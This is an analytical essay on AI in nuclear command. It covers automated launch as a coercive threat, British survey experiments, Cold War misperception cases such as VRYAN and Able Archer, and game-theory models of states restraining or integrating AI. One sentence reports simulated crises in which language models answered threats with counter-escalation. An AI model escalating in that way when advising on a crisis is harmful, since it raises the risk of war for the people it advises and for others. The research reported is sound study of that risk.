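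The United States fits this claim well. Stefanick considers its missile submarines at sea essentially invulnerable, and it keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does. It has promised to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions and to put crews on its nuclear bombers. Strategic Command's use of machine learning to analyse data does not contradict the claim, which concerns only dangerous uses of AI. But American caution may have other causes, such as the military's usual reluctance to rely on systems it cannot fully test.

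Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, and they patrol in defended waters close to home. Stefanick's analysis implies that many would probably survive a long hunt. Yet Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so would depend more on nuclear weapons early in a war. That is a different reason from doubt about its ability to retaliate.

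Russian leaders may also have less confidence in their submarines than outside analysts do. Their fear of an American conventional strike on their arsenal is some evidence of this. The argument would be circular if the only evidence of low confidence were the uncrewed weapons.

Horowitz suggests that Pakistan and North Korea might be more tempted by automation because they see themselves as highly vulnerable. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, lists six states that operate nuclear-powered missile submarines, and neither country is among them, although the list relies on a 2019 source. Without such submarines, they have to rely more on land-based weapons, which an attacker can search for.

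There is no public evidence that Pakistan or North Korea has automated its nuclear command with AI, so neither case confirms the prediction. Pakistan has promised human control over nuclear use, which is slight evidence against it. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens a pre-emptive attack if its leaders judge that a fatal strike on important strategic targets is "on the horizon". Schneider thinks that doubt about its control over its forces, though only a small nudge, could lead North Korea to use nuclear weapons first. That supports the link between vulnerability and early use, but it isn't evidence about AI. Horowitz himself calls the prediction an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

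Using AI for faster warning would not make a vulnerable state's weapons harder to find, and firing on a warning would still carry the risk of a false alarm. More launchers, better concealment and backup communications would make retaliation more certain without that risk, but they take money and time, which a poor state in the middle of a crisis may not have.

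## Does an automated launch system give its owner bargaining power?

A state could automate nuclear launch to win disputes as well as to survive an attack. It is hard to convincingly threaten a nuclear-armed rival over anything less than survival, because carrying out the threat would probably bring devastating retaliation. A machine that fires by itself might make the threat easier to believe. Survey experiments in Britain suggest that it does so modestly, but the results are inconsistent. The experiments also give a state facing such a threat little reason to build a machine of its own.

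### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still do something that might get out of hand and lead to one ("The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", in Schelling 1980, first published 1960). Using that shared risk to make an opponent give way is called brinkmanship.

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* explains the idea with two people tied together near the edge of a cliff. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe it, since both would die. But if one starts leaping about at the edge, a gust of wind could kill them both without either choosing it. The other may give in to make the leaping stop.

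A state facing such a threat has to compare the cost of giving way with the added risk of standing firm. Let p be the chance of a nuclear attack if it crosses the line its opponent has drawn, and a the chance of an accidental attack if it does not. If D is the harm from an attack and c the cost of giving way, it should give way when:

(p − a) × D > c

Suppose an attack would be 20 times as bad for the threatened state as giving way. That state should then give way if defying the threat would add more than 5 percentage points to the chance of an attack, so a threat can work even if the threatener will probably not carry it out.

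Leaders can give up some control by letting lower-ranking officers decide when to fire, putting their forces on high alert, or making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. In each case, someone still has to choose to launch, unless equipment fails. A leader who installs an automated launch system gives up that last choice too, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

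An automated launch system also removes the person whom a counter-threat might frighten. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. A threat of retaliation does not change what a launch program does unless its designers have programmed it to take retaliation into account.

The owner still has to build the system, switch it on and decide whether to include an override. If there is an override, the other side may expect the owner to use it and so refuse to back down. Without one, nobody can stop the system from firing on a false alarm.

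### The British experiments

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They ran three experiments, two on the British public and one on Members of Parliament (MPs), and registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not change them to fit the results.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because it had made nuclear threats before and had once used a partly automated launch system.

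Respondents read one of two versions of the threat, except for the MPs, who read both in random order. In the human-controlled version, Putin has given the order to his military. In the automated version, he has also announced that AI will launch a weapon if Russia's warning systems detect the NATO action. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

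Schwartz and Horowitz also told respondents in the first public survey whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed this detail from the later experiments because a real system might have an override and because the stark contrast could have exaggerated the effect.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for crossing it, which measured how well the threat worked. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

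| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to cross Putin's line | Expected risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.05); 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
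| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference; about 39% for both threats | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) | No significant difference |

The result for MPs is fairly imprecise. Nine points is a net change of about ten or eleven people. The reported p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if automation had no effect) implies a 95 percent confidence interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points.

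Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. The threat had no significant effect on any of these views. They suggest that opinion had little room to shift, since respondents already saw Russia as a serious threat and few supported disarmament. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

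An earlier draft had the same main findings as the published paper but gave more space to a comparison with a vague warning from Putin that did not mention using nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, raised fear of Russia and support for military spending and reduced support for disarmament. Threatening nuclear use openly therefore provoked a political backlash, but automating the threat did not measurably add to it.

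### How strong the results are

Automation made the threat both more believable and more effective only in the first survey, which had the starkest wording. With the milder wording, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to back down. MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the automated threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could reason with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something unprecedented. The sample was so small that the answers could also be due to chance.

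Besides telling respondents that a machine was in charge, the automated version described a second public announcement by Putin and a system already switched on. Both suggest a more determined leader, so the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of automation from the effect of those signs of resolve.

The public's fear of accidents makes the results harder to interpret. In the first survey, automation raised the expected chance of an attack by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by more than 13 points if it did not. The gap between those two chances, p − a in the formula above, therefore did not grow. Under the formula, respondents had no more reason to back down when facing an automated system than when facing Putin, but they were more willing to do so.

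They may have assumed that giving way would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the system off. Fear of an accident would then be a reason to give way quickly, and Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this fear could help the state making the threat. But if Russia left the system on, NATO would have given up Estonia and still face the risk of an accident.

### From a survey to a crisis

Unlike the survey respondents, a prime minister deciding whether to risk a nuclear war would have intelligence briefings, military advice and allies to consult, and would know that a mistake could kill millions of people. Schwartz and Horowitz point to a review of 162 paired experiments in which political elites generally reacted to changes in a scenario as the public did. They also argue that leaders find it easier to back down when voters want them to. Both points make the surveys relevant to a real crisis,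 but they do not show that a cabinet would shift by nine points.

History gives more reason for caution. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result. Sceptics count this as a failure of nuclear coercion. Automation might have made such a threat more believable, but there is no known case of a state using an automated launch system for coercion.

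A state making a threat would also have to prove that its automated system existed, since a secret system cannot frighten anyone. The experiments avoided this problem by stipulating that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would be very unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. If automation helps in a crisis, governments also have a reason to claim falsely that they have it.

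They argue that a threat can work even if the target doesn't fully believe it, and the formula supports this. Suppose that when humans control the launch, the chance of an attack is 2 percent if the target stands firm and 0.5 percent if it gives way. When the machine is on, the chance is 90 percent if the target stands firm and 1 percent if it gives way. If an attack is still 20 times as bad as giving way, the target should give way when it thinks there is more than a 4 percent chance that the machine is on.

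The owner needs far more confidence to activate the machine than to pretend it has. Suppose the owner would gain as much from winning as the target would lose from giving way, and retaliation would hurt both equally. The owner should then activate the machine only if it is at least 96 percent sure that the target will back down. If it only pretends to have activated the machine, being 31 percent sure is enough, ignoring the damage to its reputation if the target finds out.

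These figures are illustrative, but the difference between them shows why a state might find bluffing tempting. If its target believes the bluff, the state gains the same advantage as it would from a real system, with much less risk. Once targets understand this, they have more reason to doubt any claim that a launch system is automated. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a state caught bluffing to have more trouble convincing others later.

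Leaders also dislike giving up control over decisions this important. Even McGuire, who wants AI throughout nuclear command, told ChinaTalk that "pressing the button must stay with the president". A leader who is losing a war, or who trusts a machine more than the country's own generals, might still accept the risk. Such a leader's claim to have automated launch would probably be the most believable.

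### What the restrained state would lose

If State B automates its nuclear launch and State A refuses to, A gives up the chance to threaten automatic launch itself. That matters mainly if A wants to use nuclear weapons to win disputes beyond its own defence. A's threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already believable if enough of its weapons would survive the attack.

A state that fears losing its leaders and communications in a first strike would give up more by forgoing an automated launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that some leaders might see automation as a way to deter such a strike. O'Brien's alternatives, such as mobile command posts and backup communications, would serve the same purpose.

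A's refusal concerns only the launch tier. The experiments did not test AI in early warning or decision support, so they provide no evidence that a state loses bargaining power by keeping AI out of either.

A would also be exposed to B's automated threats, and building its own machine would not change that. Britain has nuclear weapons and the respondents knew it could retaliate, yet some were still more willing to back down when the threat was automated. A second machine could make retaliation more certain, but B's machine would be no less likely to fire unless its designers had programmed it to take the certainty of retaliation into account.

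However, copying B would add a second source of accidents. According to the Nautilus Institute, weapons that fire automatically are more likely to go off inadvertently. If both states had such systems, a false alarm in one could cause a real launch that set off the other system, leaving neither leader time to intervene.

A's automated launch system could help only by discouraging B's leader from switching on B's system. A secure ability to retaliate can do that too, because that leader can still be deterred. Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger second-strike forces the surest protection against automated threats. But by their own reasoning, this protection works mostly before the system is on, since those forces would not deter a computer that does not factor in the cost of retaliation.

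Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate launch, and to use war games to plan how they would respond to a state that did. Governments could also announce that they would impose economic sanctions on any state they found building such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz also favour a treaty against automated launch, with each member writing the ban into its own law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but think that a state would face worse consequences for automating launch if it had formally promised not to.

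A restrained state could also look for a response that would not trigger the automated system. In the Estonian scenario, the trigger is NATO's use of missiles or strike aircraft, so NATO might send ground troops instead. Putin could decide that ground troops also crossed his line, but a program would respond to them only if its designers had planned for it. However, the program might mistake a troop movement for an air attack.

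## How one-sided restraint changes what each state believes about the other

A state that keeps AI out of its nuclear command still has to guess how its rival's nuclear command uses AI, and the rival has to guess why the state has held back. If both guess wrong, each mistake can make the other worse.

### The crisis as the restrained state sees it

Suppose State A and State B both claim a group of islands. A bars machine learning from its warning centres and decision support, and announced this four years ago. B uses AI in its nuclear command. A's intelligence service knows that B has bought a lot of computing power for its headquarters, but not what B's software does.

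On Monday B's navy surrounds the islands. That night B's mobile missile launchers leave their garrisons in three hours, a move that took a full day in past exercises. A's analysts cannot tell whether B's staff prepared the move weeks ago or used AI to plan it in an afternoon. If they used AI, they might be able to plan an attack just as quickly. A's planners therefore assume the more dangerous explanation, that B used AI.

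A's planners had expected to see B preparing for an attack several days in advance. They now expect only a few hours' notice, and they suspect that software this good could also find A's launchers. On Tuesday the defence minister proposes adopting launch on warning for the silo-based missiles, letting two field commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, and building more missiles. The leader postpones the new missiles but approves the other two measures until the crisis ends. A has kept its ban on AI throughout, but these measures make a false alarm more dangerous.

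### Why planners assume the worst

A's planners had little evidence to work with. An article about much more advanced AI from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares detecting a breakthrough in AI with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. British and American aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive samples from that test within weeks, but nothing similar would reveal a breakthrough in AI. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, expects adversaries to assume the worst about both what a rival's AI does and where the rival has installed it, because AI is opaque and hard to verify.

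The United States made this kind of mistake about Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. As late as June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for such missiles. In September, with better satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower. By then President Kennedy, who had warned of the gap during his campaign, had already asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build land-based missiles.

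Soviet boasting had contributed to the error, and B's leaders might exaggerate their AI for the same reason. Analysts could correct the estimate from satellite photographs because launch sites are large and stay in one place, but a photograph of a command centre does not show what software its staff use.

Horowitz's model of trust in a technology, from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, helps explain how such estimates go wrong. It has three stages:

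1. **Overconfidence.** People think a new technology works better than it does. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire.
2. **Trust gap.** The technology improves, but people trust it too little, sometimes because of earlier accidents. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better ones had matured.
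3. **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

Horowitz calls the model notional, and some technologies skip the early hype. He was writing about the people who use a technology, but a state judging its rival's AI from outside can be at a different stage from the rival's own officers. This difference can lead to several kinds of error.

If A is overconfident about B's AI while B's officers judge it accurately, A will prepare for abilities that B knows it lacks. If B is overconfident, its leaders might act on the output of poor software, which would endanger A even if A had correctly judged the software to be poor. A therefore needs to estimate both how well the AI works and how much B trusts it. A could also have a trust gap, dismissing B's AI because of an old failure that B has since fixed.

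Outsiders will probably take longer than B's own officers to learn how reliable B's AI is. B's officers see the software make mistakes, while A sees mainly purchases, speeches and the occasional leak. A's ban may make this worse by giving its officers less experience with AI. Horowitz cites research he did with Lauren Kahn, which found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. A could reduce this problem by testing similar models in a laboratory disconnected from its command system.

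### When restraint leads to a riskier posture

Horowitz expects that fear of losing a fast, AI-driven conventional war could push states towards launch on warning and towards giving lower commanders advance authority to fire. The fear doesn't have to be justified. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others*, if Russia and China merely believed an American disarming strike was feasible, they would seek new capabilities and policies that would make the United States less secure.

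The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, without AI. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly secret review by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimated that 95 percent of Soviet silo-based missiles could launch on several minutes' notice. The board believed this readiness compensated for the weakness of the rest of the force. No Soviet bombers were on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were normally at sea.

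New radars and satellites had given Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. But the Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO deployed in West Germany in late 1983 cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, while the Board put it at 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. The Soviet estimate of lost warning time therefore rested partly on an exaggerated range.

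Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, publicly questioned whether the country's ageing leaders could decide in time. The Board thought he might have been arguing indirectly for delegating some launch authority to the military, but it found no evidence that Soviet leaders had delegated any.

A riskier posture can cancel the safety gained by limiting AI. Suppose that keeping AI out of decision support lowers A's yearly chance of a mistaken launch by 1 in 5,000, and that moving to launch on warning raises it by 1 in 1,000. A would then be more likely to launch by mistake than if it had adopted the AI and kept its old posture.

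That comparison does not show that A should have adopted the AI. A's planners feared what B's software could do, and they might have chosen launch on warning even with the same software, since it would not have made A's launchers harder to find. Building more missiles would add less risk of accident than launch on warning, but it would take years and might alarm B.

### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

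A state can also frighten itself with the tools it uses to assess a rival. In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack". It compared Soviet and American power using "over 40,000 weighted elements", according to a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. According to the board, these elements reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

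The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as the danger line. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. A partly redacted passage in the review reports a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of falling below 40.

The score was in effect:

100 × Soviet power ÷ American power

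If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would fall from 60 to 45. If American power then grew by another eighth, the score would fall to 40, even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. The KGB's analysts had assumed from the start that a much stronger United States might be tempted to strike, and a comparison of strength could not test that assumption.

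The computer may have made this fear look like a scientific finding. The National Security Archive describes an article that mentioned a Soviet method for computerising such comparisons and called the results "highly objective, empirically provable". The Board suspected that such a model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all had trained as engineers.

Soviet intelligence had been on alert for signs of an American surprise attack since 1981, according to a CIA study (1997). In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did not respond to the alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought their decision reduced the danger, though the officers had acted on instinct and without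 guidance.

It is not clear how much VRYAN contributed to the scare. The evidence shows that a biased model gave alarming results to people who were already worried. But the Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and Soviet leaders had other reasons for alarm, including the new American missiles.

A restrained state could build the same bias into its own assessments. If A's planners counted AI in nuclear command as a measure of strength, A would look weaker to them every time B installed more of it. They would see a growing threat even if B's intentions and A's ability to retaliate had not changed.

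American analysts made the opposite mistake. In May and August 1984, they told the government that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Board concluded that the evidence had never justified such certainty. The CIA study judged that the Soviet leaders' fear was probably genuine.

The Board recommended that analysts estimate both how likely each explanation is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a rival's alarm is propaganda and a 20 percent chance that it is real. Ignoring real alarm would cause 100 units of harm, and taking propaganda seriously would cause 5. The expected harm is 20 units from ignoring the alarm and 4 from taking it seriously, so the government should take it seriously even though it is probably propaganda.

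A's planners could use the same reasoning to justify assuming the worst about B's AI. But the harm in doing so depends on how A responds. Changing the timing of an exercise has little downside, while moving to launch on warning adds a danger of its own and may frighten B. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also warns that if an exaggerated threat never materializes, people may stop preparing for a real one.

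### The crisis as the rival sees it

State B's leaders thought that moving their launchers on Monday was defensive, because they feared that State A would destroy the launchers in their garrisons with conventional missiles. B's staff had spent six weeks planning the move, and the only AI involved scheduled the fuel trucks.

B's officials had never agreed on why A limited its AI. The foreign ministry saw the ban as reassurance that A wanted to avoid an accidental war. The general staff saw it as weakness and assumed A could not build the software, while the intelligence service suspected deception.

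On Tuesday night, B's sensors show A's missile crews preparing to fire at short notice. Nobody in B's government knows that the three-hour move prompted the preparations. The foreign ministry's explanation now looks naive, because a state worried about accidents seems unlikely to make its missiles ready for rapid launch. The intelligence service argues that A could respond this quickly only if it had been using AI in secret. On Wednesday B also adopts launch on warning, and A's planners take this as proof that they were right.

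Neither government wanted a nuclear war. A's ban failed to reassure B because B's leaders judged it alongside everything else A was doing.

### Reassurance, weakness or deception

Jervis's two models of how conflicts grow, summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, give different predictions of how B will respond to restraint. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, which brings more punishment. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions and its rival concludes that threats work. The rival then demands more, and may go too far because it no longer believes the state's warnings.

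If B is acting mainly out of fear, A's restraint should help calm it. If B wants to expand and thinks A has given in to pressure, restraint may encourage it. According to the handout, concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, knows that it is an aggressor, or gains resources it can use to demand more. Limiting AI is less risky than giving up territory in that last respect, because it does not add to B's arsenal. B may not even have asked for the limit.

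The table lists evidence that would help B's officials choose between their explanations.

| B's reading of A's ban | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | A gives safety reasons for the ban and also slows its launch procedures | A moves to launch on warning |
| Weakness | A tried and failed to build the software, or announced the ban after B threatened it | A uses capable AI elsewhere in its forces and stands firm in disputes |
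| Deception | Leaked contracts for the banned models; reactions too fast for officers using conventional software | Leaks, defectors and exercises all fit the declared limit |

A could also be cautious and behind in the technology, so evidence of weakness would not prove that its safety concerns were false. Jervis, as quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, advised people debating policy to ask what adversary behaviour would count against their own interpretation. B's general staff could ask what A would have to do to change their minds. If they cannot think of anything, their belief in A's weakness does not depend on the evidence.

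Past promises never to use nuclear weapons first suggest that reassuring a rival is difficult. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) examined how adversaries reacted to such pledges from the Soviet Union, China and India. Adversaries seemed to believe a pledge only if relations were already fairly good or the pledging state's military could not have used nuclear weapons first against them anyway.

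A rival sometimes has good reason to doubt a pledge of restraint. According to Gural's *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*, Soviet military leaders secretly kept their earlier doctrine when the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. If the same pattern holds for AI, a limit will reassure a hostile rival only if the restrained state would find it hard to reverse. Because software is easy to install in secret, a command centre whose computers are too old to run it would be more convincing, though a rival might then see the limit as weakness.

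### Russian, Chinese and American readings

How a government interprets restraint also depends on how it understands deterrence. Americans usually use the word to mean threatening a response that will discourage an attack. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and Zatsepina explains that it includes acting in advance to limit what an opponent does. She contrasts the Western preference for transparency and mutual vulnerability with Russia's use of ambiguity. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia aims to keep an adversary uncertain about "the scale, time and place of retaliatory action".

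Russian military thinkers also write about "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that it chooses what Russia wants. Someone trained in that tradition might suspect that an American announcement about limiting AI was an attempt to manipulate Russia in this way. The limit might also seem hard to believe because Russian experts have favoured using AI themselves. In 2021, experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre wrote that decisions on using strategic nuclear forces should "definitely" have AI support, with officials making the final choice. Zatsepina's evidence comes from doctrine and public statements, so it does not show how Russian leaders would react in a crisis.

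Americans could misread Russian restraint too. They might take a vague Russian promise to limit AI as deliberately ambiguous, even if it was sincere. Western analysts have assumed that Russian strategists think as they do. Some believed that Russia planned to exploit a shortage of small American nuclear weapons, but Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, found no such reasoning in Russian military doctrine.

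China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but some Western specialists regard this promise as a tactic. Alberque (2025) writes that China's proposal for a no-first-use treaty is "not all that it seems", partly because it would leave out nuclear-armed states that have not joined the NPT. He also objects that it ignores the central purpose of deterrence. Anyone with those suspicions would probably be equally wary of a Chinese promise to limit AI in its nuclear forces.

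The Chinese word usually translated as deterrence, *weishe*, also covers pressing an opponent to act against its will. Chinese planners might therefore ask what the United States hoped to gain from announcing a limit. Limits on AI in American decision support would also not ease their fear of conventional strikes on China's missiles.

American debates put more weight on allies. *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling*, a 2021 opinion article in Defense One, argues that an American no-first-use pledge would divide NATO and would not be enough to change an adversary's behaviour. An American who accepted that argument might worry that one-sided limits on AI would weaken allies' confidence, even if a Chinese official saw the same limits as ordinary prudence.

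A restrained state may be more convincing if it says it limits AI out of self-interest. B's leaders have little reason to trust A's goodwill, but they could more easily believe that A's generals had tested a warning model, found that it misled their officers, and decided not to use it.

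## When restraint is a stable choice: the game theory

A state's claim that it limits AI out of self-interest is believable only if restraint leaves it better off than copying its rival would. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when it does. No one appears to have published a payoff model of AI in nuclear command. The closest work concerns races to build other risky technologies, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking at most tasks. The model below is therefore only an illustration, and its numbers do not measure any real state.

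### A model with three numbers

Suppose State A and State B each decide, at the same time, whether to restrain or integrate in one tier of their nuclear forces. The results depend on three numbers:

- g is what a state gains by being the only one to integrate, such as faster decisions or more bargaining power.
- e is what a restrained state loses when only its rival integrates.
- r is what each integrated system costs both states by making war more likely. A's system costs B too, because a mistaken launch by A would land on B.

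If both integrate, neither has an advantage, and each bears the added war risk from two systems. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −e − r, g − r |
| A integrates | g − r, −e − r | −2r, −2r |

If B restrains, A gets 0 by restraining and g − r by integrating, so integrating is better for A when g > r. If B integrates, A gets −e − r by restraining and −2r by integrating, so integrating is better when e > r. B faces the same two comparisons.

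Only losses that A could avoid by integrating AI count toward e. This excludes the danger that B's AI poses to A's submarines, which lowers A's payoff by the same amount whether or not A integrates.

### Four possible games

The two comparisons can produce four games. In the examples below, r is always 2. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

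When both g and e are greater than r, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. With g = 3 and e = 5, the payoffs are:

| | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| A integrates | 1, −7 | −4, −4 |

Each state does better by integrating AI, whatever the other does, so both integrate and get −4, even though mutual restraint would give each of them 0. Those who want to match the rival can accept this matrix and add, as Dodge and Hochberg do, that no treaty could prevent cheating. Supporters of reciprocal restraint can also accept it if they think the states would catch enough of the cheating.

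When only e is greater than r, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. With g = 1 and e = 5:

| | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| A integrates | −1, −7 | −4, −4 |

In this matrix, A wants to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint is stable and gives both states their best result, but mutual integration is also stable. It is the most favorable matrix for reciprocal restraint, because two states that trust each other need no threat of punishment to maintain it.

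When only g is greater than r, the game is chicken. With g = 3 and e = 1:

| | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A integrates | 1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Each state wants to be the only one to integrate, but if its rival has done so, it should hold back and accept −3 rather than −4. A state can therefore win by convincing its rival that it has integrated and will not back down. The case for using automated launch to win disputes relies on this logic. If both states integrate, both get −4, the worst result. In Payne's simulated crises between language models, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, which is a bad sign for leaders who might take such a model's advice in a game of chicken.

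When neither g nor e is greater than r, restraint is always best. With g = 1 and e = 1:

| | B restrains | B integrates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| A integrates | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

This matrix matches the argument for unilateral restraint. If B integrates anyway, A is worse off than before, but copying B would lower A's payoff by another point.

The model also allows r to be negative, meaning that AI makes war less likely, for instance by catching false alarms. In that case, if g and e are positive, both states should integrate AI, and both are better off than under mutual restraint. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes an "optimist" argument of this kind for automated retaliation.

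### When the two states have different payoffs

In the matrices above, one-sided restraint is stable only in chicken, but it can also be stable when the two states have different payoffs. Suppose A has g = 1 and e = 1, perhaps because its forces are secure, while B has g = 3 and e = 5. A does better by restraining and B does better by integrating, whatever the other does. When they do so, A gets −3 and B gets 1. A would fall to −4 by integrating, and B would fall to 0 by restraining, so neither has a reason to change.

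A might do better by offering B something in return for restraint. Restraint loses B 1 and gains A 3, so a transfer worth between 1 and 3 would leave both better off, provided B kept its side of the deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a self-enforcing deal of this kind, in which the lagging state gives up one technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. They find that when technological leadership brings large rewards, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

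### Why some models leave out restraining alone

The argument for restraining alone depends on counting the war risk from each system separately. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead models two countries that suffer a shared loss if either chooses a faster, riskier pace of development over a normal one. The country that builds AGI first gets a larger reward than the other.

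Suppose that a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of finishing first from 50 to 75 percent, and that finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second. Speeding up is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is less than 2, and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is more than 2.

Neither Chicken nor a game in which restraint is always best can arise in this model, because the shared risk is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. A country whose rival has already sped up therefore adds no risk by doing the same. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second country speeding up made catastrophe more likely. That assumption seems better for nuclear command, where a second AI system could also cause a false alarm.

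### Safer AI can make restraint harder

Making AI safer lowers r, but it can leave both states worse off. With g still at 3 and e at 5, both states restrain if r is 6. If r falls to 4, they are in a stag hunt and can still restrain if they trust each other. At 2 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both integrate and each gets −4. Further improvement helps. At r = 0.5 both still integrate, but each gets −1. Partial progress on safety is therefore the most dangerous kind if it leads governments to install systems they would otherwise have avoided.

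*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds the same effect in a more detailed model. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology that they understand better over time. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets between 0 and −1, closer to −1 the more hostile the states are.

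In one example with fairly low hostility, the result depends on the risk that deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is behind the other. Between 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a cautious version and the state that is behind still waits. Below 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing this risk from just above 17 percent to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

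The model also suggests that a state that is behind may deploy early if hostility is high and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of working, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it has room to be more careful. A restrained state that is only waiting for safer AI might therefore abandon restraint if it believes its rival is about to win.

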